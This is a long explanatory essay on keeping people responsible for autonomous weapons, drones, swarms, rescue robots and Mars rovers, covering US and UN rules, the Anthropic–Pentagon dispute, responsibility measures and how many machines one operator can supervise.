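Other researchers might object to even asking whether a machine could fill the human's place. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, criticise the widespread habit of treating people as parts of a work system. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) criticises models that assume one person works with one machine, because responding to a wildfire or a pandemic involves many scattered teams using many kinds of technology. Both criticisms make simply replacing a person with a machine look unrealistic. But an organisation can also redesign the work so that nobody has to fill the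 old role, as happened with lift operators.

Some of the case would hold even then. A rescue robot would still have to work among rescuers and survivors, though none of them would have to operate it. If the purpose of a dive is for scientists to understand the seafloor, as it was in Jason's control room, a machine that understood it for them would only partly achieve that purpose.

Woods also draws on the mathematician Norbert Wiener to contrast literal-minded machines with people, who are sensitive to context and "have a stake in outcomes". Machines may become less literal-minded as they improve, but the lives of the troops below a drone will still depend on what it does. On this view, people have a reason to want a say in the mission even if they could not help the machine carry it out any better.

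## The case that someone must remain answerable

Some people would keep a human in charge of grave decisions even if a machine would decide better. Suppose a weapon could tell enemy vehicles from civilian ones more accurately than any soldier. When it killed someone, the victim's family, a court or a parliament could still ask who had decided on the attack, and why. The weapon's software might produce an explanation, but nobody could put the software on trial, and few people would regard switching it off as a punishment.

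The argument starts from the claim that someone should be answerable for any decision to kill people or put many lives at risk. Being answerable means being able to give reasons for the decision, and to accept blame or punishment if the reasons are bad. Only people can do this, so a person must make the decision.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because organisations can answer for things that none of their members decided. A carmaker pays compensation for faulty brakes even if nobody chose to make them faulty. Defenders of the argument can reply that paying compensation is not the same as giving reasons, and that an organisation can give its reasons only through people. But this shows only that someone must have made some decision, such as sending the weapon to a certain area for a certain purpose, not that a person must approve each shot.

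Keeping a human reviewer so that someone is answerable will also lead to more deaths if the reviewer makes worse decisions than the machine. This harm is much smaller when a person authorises the mission and the machine then carries it out, so the argument for answerability is easier to defend for a commander than for an operator at the trigger.

### Legal, moral and political responsibility

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a mistake that someone did answer for. In August 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and the platoon's snipers and machine-gunners reported seeing movement. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. Ramos immediately admitted responsibility to the commander.

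Ramos had a legal duty as the officer who gave the order. Moral responsibility depends on what a person knew and could have done, and his blame is lighter because every report pointed the same way. Political control is the power to choose the aims. Elected leaders had sent the platoon to Afghanistan, and neither Ramos nor the snipers had any say in that.

Legal, moral and political responsibility could each keep a different person in an autonomous system. An army can satisfy a legal duty by naming an officer. Moral responsibility requires someone who understands the situation and has the power to change it. Political control requires a government that can set and change the machine's aims, which it might do without any operators.

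Ramos concludes that machines should inform lethal decisions in close ground combat but not make them. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and Ramos thinks AI can calculate the odds but cannot judge. This is mostly a claim about what AI can do, and Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean. If an AI could assess a street better than a Ranger, the remaining argument for a human would be that only a person could report to the commander and mean what they said.

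### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let a weapon's commander or operator exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but its glossary does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service (2024) reads the rule as requiring human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. The words "human in the loop" do not appear in the directive, and Horowitz says the drafters left them out on purpose.

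How closely a person must be involved depends on the type of weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets that an operator has selected, individually or as a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Naming a model of tank is not specific enough, so a weapon that looks for any tank of that model and attacks it without further input is autonomous. The person using an autonomous weapon chooses its mission rather than its targets.

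The directive requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator. The people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must follow the law of war. The directive therefore requires an accountable person for each mission. Horowitz imagines a future robot aircraft with orders to attack enemy bombers, which finds them and launches its missiles without asking anyone. The commander who authorised the mission would be accountable for every missile.

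It also puts duties on the organisation. Before approving a new autonomous weapon, senior officials must check that its design allows for human judgment and that its operators can understand it. Weapons that defend ships and bases under an operator's supervision are exempt from these reviews if they fire only at objects such as missiles, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Such duties need staff, but Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

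Nuclear weapons are the main exception. In 2022, the US committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. This comes close to requiring a person for each action, and the scale of the possible harm is a good reason for it.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary a week later, worried that a quick revision might cut testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions.

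The directive applies only to weapons, so it arguably leaves out software that only recommends targets to people. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would help keep someone answerable, because a person who approves a list of targets may have had little to do with drawing it up.

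### The UN talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been working since 2024 on recommendations for a review conference in November 2026. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that the group was still sharply divided after its March session. Several states wanted a binding requirement for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life.

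The talks run by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. Any new treaty would also need ratification after the conference, so at the end of 2026 no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force. The general law of war still applies to these weapons. Similarly, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the policies of Australia's coalition partners on human involvement use three different wordings but rest on the same law.

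The proposed phrase, "context-appropriate" control, does not specify how directly a person must be involved in each strike. It might mean approving every strike in a crowded city, but only authorising the mission in an empty stretch of sea. This flexibility is sensible, but it also lets governments accept the same wording while disagreeing about whether a person must make each decision to fire.

### Ships, spacecraft and civilian drones

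At sea, one person traditionally answers for the whole voyage. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires every ship to be in the charge of a qualified master. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has drafted a code for autonomous cargo ships, which it planned to adopt in a non-binding form in May 2026 and make binding by 2032. Its working group on autonomous ships agreed in 2023 that every such ship should have a human master, however autonomous it is. The master need not be on board but should have the means to intervene when necessary. Under this arrangement, the master is responsible for the voyage without having to approve each steering decision.

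Space law requires much less. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state is responsible for all its national activities in space, and private ones require its "authorization and continuing supervision". A company's Moon lander therefore needs a government that licenses and oversees it, but the treaty does not require anyone to watch the landing. NASA's rovers are a government activity, so the United States answers for them directly.

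American rules for civilian drones are moving in the same direction. Since 2016, a small drone flown for business has needed a remote pilot in command, who is directly responsible for the flight and has the final say over it. Someone must keep the drone in sight, and each pilot may fly only one at a time, unless the Federal Aviation Administration grants a waiver. In August 2025 the agency proposed rules for routine flights beyond visual line of sight that would shift most of the responsibility from the pilot to the company. The company would appoint a supervisor for its operations as a whole, and coordinators to watch the flights and step in when needed.

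The shift makes sense for parcel deliveries, where a company can predict the main risks and insure against them. It would be harder to accept for a decision to kill, because the victim's family cannot get a reason for the death from an insurance payout.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over who may set the limits on military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon adopted a policy early in the year requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

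The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

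The dispute was largely about political control. The White House memorandum, issued during it, states that no company may be able to disable or materially alter an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also makes commanders and agency heads accountable for ensuring that the use of AI respects civil liberties. The case for government control is that voters can remove a government but not a supplier, and that a commander cannot answer for a weapon that a company might switch off during a battle.

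The argument for the company is that a supplier is morally responsible for what it knowingly helps others do, whatever the chain of command. A firm that thinks a use is wrong can fairly refuse to sell for it. But the government has a much better argument against a firm keeping influence over a product after the sale than against it refusing to sell. The appeals court had to decide whether the designation was lawful, not who would answer for an autonomous attack.

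### Blame without control

Rules that name a responsible person can be unfair to that person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who is blamed for a failure they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company that made it.

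In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while a safety operator sat at the wheel. US crash investigators found that the operator had been looking at a phone, and they criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber had designed the car's software to sound an alert only once a collision was unavoidable, and the alert came about 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the operator to react. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The operator could have braked and was partly to blame, but Uber had chosen to rely on one person to stay alert for hours in a car that rarely needed help.

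*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) explains how an operator can have a duty without the control needed to carry it out. An organisation may give an operator a job without the authority to do it. Or the operator may have the authority but get all their information about a target from the machine whose judgment they are supposed to check. The law may still hold the operator fully responsible.

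A defender of answerability can accept this objection. If the operator had no real control, the organisation named the wrong person, and it should either give that person the time, information and authority to act or blame whoever had them. Politicians often defend autonomous weapons by promising that a human will be in the loop. The objection is stronger against that promise, because an army could keep it just by seating someone in front of a button.

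### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer propose a way to detect such empty roles. They measure causal responsibility, meaning how much a person contributes to what happens, and set aside blame. The measure uses entropy, which quantifies uncertainty. A yes-or-no decision that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of one bit, and one whose result is already known has zero.

Let *Z* be the final decision and *Y* the machine's recommendation. In a simple case, the person's share is

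share = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

The operator's share is the uncertainty about the decision that remains once the recommendation is known, divided by the uncertainty before it is known. If an observer can predict the operator's decision exactly from the recommendation, no uncertainty remains and the share is zero.

Suppose an operator and a machine each judge whether vehicles are enemies, and half of them are. The operator has a poor view in 90% of cases and is right 70% of the time in those. In the other 10%, the view is clear and the operator is right 99% of the time. The machine also makes errors, independently of the operator's. A sensible operator overrules the machine only when the operator's judgment is more reliable than the machine's.

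If the machine is right 90% of the time, the operator should trust it except when the view is clear. With a clear view, the two disagree in 10.8% of cases, so the operator overrules the machine in 1.08% of all cases. For a decision that departs from the recommendation with probability *q*, the remaining uncertainty is −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*), which here is 0.086 bits. The decisions split evenly between yes and no, so *H*(*Z*) is one bit and the operator's share is about 9%. The same calculation for other machines gives these figures:

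| Machine is right | Operator overrules it | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 99% |
| 80% | 2.1% | 14% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 9% |
| 98% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 99.5% | never | 0% |

The operator is in the loop in every row, since nothing happens until he or she decides. But the operator's share falls sharply once the machine is more reliable than his or her usual view, and reaches zero when the machine is more reliable than even his or her best view. Douer and Meyer conclude that policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading, because a person can hold an important role and still contribute very little.

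An operator with a low share can still be useful. Over 1,000 decisions, the machine that is right 90% of the time would make 100 errors alone and 91 with the operator, and any of the nine prevented errors might have killed someone. A high share can also reflect poor decisions, since an operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100%. The measure is reliable only if conditions stay the same and someone knows how accurate the operator and the machine are, which is rarely true in a war.

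It is also an average over many cases, whereas a court judges a single case. An earlier measure of causal responsibility, which Douer and Meyer discuss, applies to a single past event. A person's score is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person's choice. If a strike needed the operator's approval and the operator gave it, *N* is zero and the score is 1, because refusing would have stopped the strike. So the same operator could have a 3% share of the decisions on average and full causal responsibility for one of them.

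Given the second number, it may be fair to ask the operator for reasons, but the first makes it unfair to ask only the operator, because someone designed the job so that agreeing with the machine was nearly always the right thing to do.

### From control to command

For years the best-known standard for human involvement in autonomous weapons was "meaningful human control". Its supporters want commanders and operators to have enough information to make conscious decisions, and to be able to intervene. The US government has consistently opposed the phrase, for much the same reason Horowitz would drop "in the loop".

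Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, object that "control" assumes a machine with little autonomy and a supervisor who micromanages it. They would move responsibility up to the commander. They draw on Australian military doctrine, which separates command from control. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and uses them to lead and make decisions. Control is narrower and concerns how subordinates carry out their orders.

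Their proposal is modeled on mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army. The commander explains an operation's purpose and intended result, sets the rules and the acceptable risk, and lets subordinates work out how to carry it out. The commander then follows progress and adjusts the plan. If the subordinates are a group of robot aircraft, the commander might tell them to keep enemy bombers away from a port until dawn, forbid attacks on anything else, and let them choose their routes and timing.

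This deals with much of the crumple-zone problem. A commander who can refuse to use the machines, limit them or recall them has real control over whether the attack happens. In Douer and Meyer's terms, the commander may have a large share in the decision to send the aircraft, even if an operator watching the aircraft would have almost none in each shot. This also fits Directive 3000.09, which provides for human judgment but doesn't require it at the moment of firing.

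The comparison between machines and human subordinates is weaker on punishment. Mission command works partly because lieutenants are answerable too. A lieutenant who understands the commander's purpose can refuse an order that has become unlawful, and can face a court martial for a crime. Hepworth and colleagues themselves judge that machines meet several of the principles of mission command only in some contexts. When a machine replaces the lieutenant, the commander must also answer for the machine's decisions, often without having seen the situation in which it made them.

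The commander could therefore become a crumple zone too. If the aircraft mistook an airliner for a bomber because of a flaw that the manufacturer knew about and the commander did not, blaming the commander would be as unfair as blaming an operator. Testing, training and honest information about a weapon's limits make it fair to hold a commander responsible, so the reviews in the Pentagon's directive matter more than its phrase about judgment.

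Moving responsibility up to commanders also works only while they make the decisions themselves. If an AI recommends the missions and becomes so good at it that a sensible commander nearly always accepts its recommendations, the commander's measured share of responsibility will shrink as the operator's did. A government could still require the commander to sign the order and explain it. But the commander would increasingly be explaining why they trusted the AI, and the people affected by the attack would have to decide whether to accept that as an answer.

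## Does more autonomy mean fewer people?

If operators are a stopgap, the number of people needed for each uncrewed vehicle should fall as the vehicle does more by itself. The best-documented figures are for three US Air Force drones. The Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, watch the ground from medium altitude and can fire missiles. The Global Hawk flies much higher, carries no weapons and collects far more imagery.

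### Counting the people behind a drone

The Air Force needed about 170 people to keep one Predator or Reaper over an area around the clock, and about 260 for a Global Hawk, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*. Each of these patrols used about four aircraft, since no single one could stay up indefinitely. The article is undated, but it must be from before 2018, when the Air Force retired the Predator.

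Few of the people who staff a drone patrol fly the aircraft. Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems* gives staffing numbers from a chart in the Defense Science Board's 2012 report. A Predator patrol took 76 maintainers and 52 analysts, who study the video and other data. A Global Hawk patrol took 108 maintainers and 96 analysts. Pilots and the sensor operators who work the cameras made up less than 15% of the staff for either aircraft. The Air Force spokesman quoted in *Apples and Oranges* put the number of Global Hawk analysts at 160. The two counts probably used different definitions of "analyst" or came from different years.

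A graphic apparently from 2015, The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area*, lists the jobs for one 24-hour patrol:

| Place | Jobs | People |
|---|---|---|
| Launch and recovery, near the area of operations | 55 maintainers, 4 pilots, 4 sensor operators | 63 |
| Mission control, linked by satellite | 10 pilots, 10 sensor operators, 10 mission coordinators, 16 leaders, 8 maintainers | 54 |
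| Analysis | 30 video crew, 23 leaders, 16 weapons and tactics staff, 14 maintainers, 12 signals intelligence staff | 95 |

These add up to 212, about 40 more than the Air Force's 170. Nearly all of the difference comes from the analysis staff, which numbered 52 in the 2012 chart.

CSIS's *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force* (2021) puts the number of pilots needed for a patrol at 13, ten of them at mission control. A patrol needs that many because pilots work in shifts and someone must always be at the controls. The other three pilots take off and land the aircraft from a base near the fighting, because a satellite signal takes about half a second to reach the aircraft and return, which is too slow for landing by hand. One of those three stays on standby throughout the mission, so at least two pilots are on duty at any moment for one aircraft on station.

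Automating the flying would therefore remove only a small share of the 212 people. Automatic take-off and landing, which the US Army already uses on its version of the Predator, would remove at most the eight pilots and sensor operators at the launch site, or 4%. Automating all the flying and the camera work would remove 28 people, or 13%. The maintainers and analysts would remain until their work was automated too.

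These figures are weak evidence against the stopgap view, because the Predator was never very autonomous. The Defense Science Board pointed out that the Predator's designers built it to show what a remotely operated aircraft could do and gave little thought to which tasks a computer could take over. The Board expected more autonomy to cut staff in all three large groups. One operator could manage several aircraft, equipment that monitored its own health would need fewer maintainers, and software could help the analysts, who were about a third of the staff. The published staff counts do not cover the same mission before and after such changes, so they cannot be used to test that expectation.

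The counts are also old. The newest is CSIS's from 2021, which found 49 people in mission control and 59 at the launch site, excluding analysts. In 2012 the Air Force called crewing its uncrewed aircraft its most critical staffing problem. *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the Air Force still had too few pilots and sensor operators. By 2024 it had enough, which officials credited to high retention and reduced requirements, neither of which was necessarily related to automation.

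### Per aircraft, per hour and in total

Taking the crew out of the cockpit did not make the Air Force's Predator and Reaper cheap to staff. CSIS compared military and civilian personnel costs for the Air Force's remotely piloted and crewed aircraft from 2010 to 2017. Per aircraft, personnel for the Predator cost about as much as for an F-16 fighter, and personnel for the Reaper cost about as much as for an F-22. General Atomics, which makes the Predator and Reaper, helped pay for the study.

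The remotely piloted aircraft cost considerably less per flight hour than crewed ones. A Reaper flew almost 1,500 hours a year at its peak, while most crewed surveillance aircraft flew between 400 and 800. Personnel costs stayed about the same however much an aircraft flew, so more flying spread them over more hours.

The total did not fall, because commanders wanted all the extra surveillance they could get, as the law of stretched systems predicts. The Global Hawk could do much of the work of the U-2, a crewed spy plane, but the U-2 fleet kept flying 16,000 to 17,000 hours a year while the Global Hawks built up to more than 32,000. By 2017 the Predators and Reapers were flying 385,000 hours a year, about six times as many as all crewed surveillance aircraft combined.

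A simplified example shows how all three results can be true at once. Suppose an air force has ten crewed aircraft, each with 40 staff and 600 flying hours a year, and adds ten remotely piloted ones, each with 40 staff and 1,500 flying hours a year.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People per aircraft | 40 | 40 |
| People per 1,000 flying hours | 67 | 38 |
| People in total | 400 | 800 |

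A critic of drones can accurately cite the total number of staff, and a manufacturer the number per flight hour. The air force could have replaced the old aircraft with four new ones and got the same 6,000 hours from 160 people, but it chose more surveillance. Staff per flight hour is the best guide to whether the technology saves labour, while the total is the best guide to how many people to recruit.

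CSIS left the analysts out of its comparison, reasoning that a crewed aircraft carrying the same camera for the same time would need just as many. That is fair for choosing between a crewed aircraft and a drone, but less helpful to a commander planning a larger drone fleet, who will still have to find the analysts.

CSIS expects larger savings where peacetime demand is lower, such as in air combat or on missile-carrying ships. Operators could train on simulators while the vehicles sat in storage. But it warns that the savings will not come if the military staffs uncrewed vehicles like crewed ones, as the Air Force did when it copied the shifts and supervision of its ordinary squadrons.

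### How many vehicles can one person handle?

The obvious way to use fewer operators is to give each one more vehicles. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use the title term for the number of robots one person can operate at once. Two quantities determine this number. Neglect time, *NT*, is how long a vehicle can run unattended before its performance drops too low. Interaction time, *IT*, is how long the operator then needs to restore its performance.

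Suppose a vehicle runs for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help. As soon as the operator has helped it, there are 10 free minutes in which to help five others. The operator then returns to the first vehicle just as it needs attention again, and can handle six in all. In general,

fan-out = *NT* / *IT* + 1.

A more autonomous vehicle runs longer on its own and needs less help, so its fan-out is higher. If the neglect time in the example doubled to 20 minutes, one person could handle 11 vehicles.

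This is an upper limit, because it leaves no time for a vehicle to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time, *WT*, to the time each vehicle spends needing help:

fan-out = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1.

With 3 minutes of waiting, the operator in the example can handle only 10/5 + 1 = 3 vehicles, half as many as before, even though the vehicles are just as capable.

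A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of delay in an experiment with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each person supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences and had to change the plan when something unexpected happened. The amount of computer help varied between groups, from a table of times to a system that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

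Aircraft waited an average of 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed that anything was wrong, compared with 35 seconds in a queue. Including these waits cut the predicted fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on the kind of help. The loss was smallest for the most automated system, which supports the idea that autonomy reduces the number of operators needed, but it was still over a third.

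One version of the software gave more help by warning of busy periods ahead and suggesting changes to the schedule. But its users spent so long perfecting the schedule that they neglected the aircraft, and longer queues built up. Each group had only three people, so the exact percentages could easily change in a larger experiment.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) identifies another problem with neglect time, which is that it combines how long the robot can work alone with how long the operator thinks it can. An operator who returns every 5 minutes to a robot that could run for 10 will handle fewer robots than the robot's abilities allow. A better robot raises the number one operator could handle, but operators reach that number only if they know how good the robot is.

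### When several vehicles fail at once

The formula works for vehicles that need help at evenly spaced times. Six vehicles with the figures above keep the operator busy for all 12 minutes out of every 12. Several studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite found that performance suffers badly once operators are busy more than 70% of the time, which would limit this operator to four vehicles.

Even four aircraft may be too many for one operator if they fail together. If a storm sends six off course at once and each takes 2 minutes to correct, the last must wait 10 minutes for help. If an aircraft can survive for only 3 minutes without help, the operator will save two and lose four. Longer neglect times do not solve this problem, because they make failures less frequent without making them less likely to coincide. Aircraft of the same type flying in the same place share weather, software and radio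 links, so one cause can disable many of them.

Planners therefore have to staff for the worst few minutes rather than the average. Extra operators can stand by for those minutes, but they will have little to do the rest of the time. Alternatively, the vehicles can have a safe way to wait, such as landing, which is easy for a small drone but impossible for an aircraft over the sea.

### One commander and a hundred robots

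An operator can control many more vehicles by giving orders to groups. If a 2-minute order sends 20 vehicles to search a district, each takes only 6 seconds of the operator's time. If they then run for 10 minutes, the formula gives a fan-out of 101. This works as long as no vehicle needs individual attention.

The research agency DARPA tested this kind of group control in OFFSET, a programme that sent swarms of small robots into mock towns at army training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes one team's final trial, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The robots were drones and ground vehicles, most costing between $750 and $3,900. They looked for coded tags that stood for enemies, bombs and intelligence.

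The commander worked in a room with no view of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed them as symbols over a model of the town. Before the mission, the team wrote a plan in phases, which the commander could launch with a few commands. After that, the commander mostly issued "tactics", such as watching a building. Software could choose which robots to send, and each robot found its own route.

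Adams and colleagues answer "Yes!" to the question in their paper's title. To measure workload, they recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. Every five seconds, an algorithm combined these into a score, with 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 scores, 377 (about 3%) were overloads. The longest unbroken overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds.

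The worst day was the one with important visitors. The team wanted as many robots as possible in the air, so the commander stepped in early to free robots that were blocking one another, instead of giving them the usual time to clear the blockage themselves. During those 35 minutes, 16% of the scores were overloads. The extra work came mainly from new orders, which took longest when the commander picked particular robots.

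The trial is good evidence that one trained person can direct a swarm this size for an hour or more, but weaker evidence about how ordinary soldiers would do, because there were only two commanders and both had helped to develop the system. Rain forced four of the 12 measured shifts into a hotel conference room, where all the robots were simulated. On the main outdoor days the swarm had 81 to 93 real robots, and simulated ones brought the total above 100. The team could not measure visual workload under the headset, so it used an average from a model of another task.

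A commander with a low workload score may still be supervising poorly. Cummings and Mitchell's operators lost the most time to problems they had not noticed, and such problems don't add to an operator's workload.

The one-to-100 ratio also leaves out people outside the control room. Safety spotters watched the robots in the field. Others replaced the drones' batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes, and somebody walked through the launch area with a device that revived robots the mock enemy had "neutralised". A teammate set up the software that passed the commander's orders to the robots. On one windy day the radio network failed repeatedly for an hour and a half, and each time the team restarted it, they had to restart every vehicle too.

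The other OFFSET team, from the defence company Northrop Grumman, described its human roles more explicitly. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) reports that one user controlled 174 vehicles. But the team had settled on five roles, based partly on how much work one person could handle. A commander made the plan, and an operator turned it into orders for the swarm. A "health engineer" watched the network and dealt with faulty robots, a field officer ran the launch area, and support staff recovered the vehicles and prepared them to go out again.

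The operator could ask the health engineer to take over an individual robot. This makes sense because a single robot with a problem can take as much attention as an order to 20 working ones. One person could direct 174 vehicles partly because somebody else could handle the exceptions.

Some of these staff were there because this was an experiment. A real operation would not need people to revive the enemy's victims, and Taranta and colleagues expect the need for field support to shrink as the hardware improves. Longer-lasting batteries alone would save a good deal of work. On this evidence, though, software has reduced the number of people giving orders much faster than the number looking after the machines.

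### The rule for rescue robots

Rescue teams have worked with much lower ratios, and usually with more people than robots. Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke proposed a rule for the safe number of people:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1.

A payload is whatever the robot carries to do its job, such as a camera. Under the rule, a drone with one camera needs three people, one to fly it, one to study the pictures and one to look out for the team's safety. Two such drones need five. The rule allows no economies of scale, so a swarm of 100 robots with a camera each would need 201 people.

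Murphy and Burke asked which roles in an urban search and rescue team could safely be merged or handed to a machine, and based their answer on what each person has to look at. Someone steering a robot through rubble has to watch for obstacles, while someone looking for survivors has to study details that may have nothing to do with the route. The safety officer has to watch the people and hazards nearby rather than either screen. Merging these roles leaves one of these views unwatched part of the time.

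Murphy's *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies* cites experiments in which two rescuers sharing one robot did nine times better at finding a victim than one rescuer alone. Teams have also operated robots at real disasters. When Kilauea erupted in Hawaii in 2018, Murphy's organisation sent three drone squads. Two had a pilot, an observer and a data manager, and the third had only a pilot and an observer.

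An incident after Hurricane Michael later that year shows how an extra observer can help. Two squads were mapping neighbouring areas with drones that largely flew themselves. One squad had marked out an area that overlapped the other's, and both drones entered the overlap at the same height. The more experienced squad saw the other drone, changed altitude and broke off its flight. The other squad may never have noticed. Software that shared the flight plans might have prevented the conflict, so the incident supports having some check more than it supports having a permanent human observer.

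Murphy's argument for keeping people holds even if robots are capable. Many rescue missions are meant to let someone see a place they cannot enter, and Murphy and Burke conclude that no advance in autonomy would eliminate the human from those missions. They are right about the person who wants to see the place. When an engineer inspects a damaged bridge through a drone's camera, the flight is for the engineer, and replacing the engineer would change its purpose. But the engineer does not need a pilot if the drone can fly itself, and there may not need to be one drone per engineer.

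The rule is best understood as a safe starting point for robots that people steer closely in dangerous places. OFFSET broke it by a wide margin, but it used cheap robots in a mock town, where spotters kept watch and a crash had minor consequences. A crash is more dangerous in a disaster area, where drones share the sky with helicopters and fly above survivors. Adding people also brings some risks, since Murphy attributes more than half of disaster robot failures to human error, often by people who have hardly slept.

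### Drone wingmen and delivery fleets

The US Air Force's next attempt to have one person direct several aircraft is the robot wingman. Prototypes have flown since 2025, and Lieutenant General Cropsey has warned that directing such aircraft overwhelms pilots.

Fan-out helps explain why. The OFFSET commander had no other task, while a fighter pilot also has an aircraft to fly. If flying takes half the pilot's attention, the 2 minutes of help each wingman needs will take 4, and a fan-out of six will fall to three. The wingmen are also most likely to need orders when the fighting starts, which is when the pilot has least time to give them. More autonomy would help, because a wingman that needs only a target area and a set of limits can receive both before the fight.

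Adams says in Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* that delivery drones make business sense at scale, but that this will require a single person to be responsible for many of them. Parcel flights suit this arrangement because they follow known routes and a drone in trouble can often land. In the United States, though, a company needs a waiver to have one pilot fly more than one small drone at once.

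Researchers know less about how many robots one person can safely control than the OFFSET headline suggests. In *How many Robots is too many?*, Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski searched for studies since 2000 of one person controlling several mobile robots and found 35 that met their criteria. They say that information about such systems is scarce and that some industries remain unstudied.

One proposal for larger aircraft is to let a group of pilots share a fleet, an arrangement engineers call m:N, for *m* pilots and *N* aircraft. Aircraft would then spend less time waiting for help than if each pilot had a fixed set. For example, if three aircraft needed help at once, three pilots sharing a fleet of 18 could take one each, while a single pilot with those three in a fixed set of six would have to leave two waiting. Pilots sharing a fleet must be able to take over an aircraft they have not been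 watching, and they need time to work out what it is doing.

Pilots who supervise several aircraft also have to talk to air traffic control. Uncrewed Systems Technology (2024) reports that it is very hard for one pilot to talk to several controllers at once, which a pilot with aircraft in several sectors would have to do. Better autopilots will not solve this problem. Until aircraft and controllers can exchange routine messages without speech, the number of aircraft per pilot may depend more on how many radio calls one person can answer than on how well the aircraft fly.

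## Mars rovers: how the human share of the work has changed

Mars rovers show more clearly than the Air Force's drones how a job changes when a machine takes over part of it. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) has driven rovers on Mars since 1997, and software has taken over parts of the drivers' work one at a time.

### A day's plan

In December 2025, Mars was about 362 million kilometres away and a radio signal took about 20 minutes to reach it, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. If an operator saw the rover heading for a rock, the picture would already be 20 minutes old, and an order to stop would take another 20 minutes to arrive. NASA's newest rover, Perseverance, has a top speed of about 152 metres an hour, according to Brown's *Perseverance has driven a marathon across Mars* (2026), so it could drive about 100 metres in those 40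 minutes.

People send the rover a plan and find out afterwards how it went. For *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten people who worked on Perseverance or its predecessor, Curiosity, about how they plan. Scientists set milestones for the next two or three months, then outline the next three to five sols, or Martian days. The detailed plan for a single sol starts from the rover's latest data. Scientists propose observations, engineers run simulations to see how many the rover can make, and the two groups negotiate until they agree. Engineers then translate the plan into commands. Hundreds of people have to coordinate to do all this.

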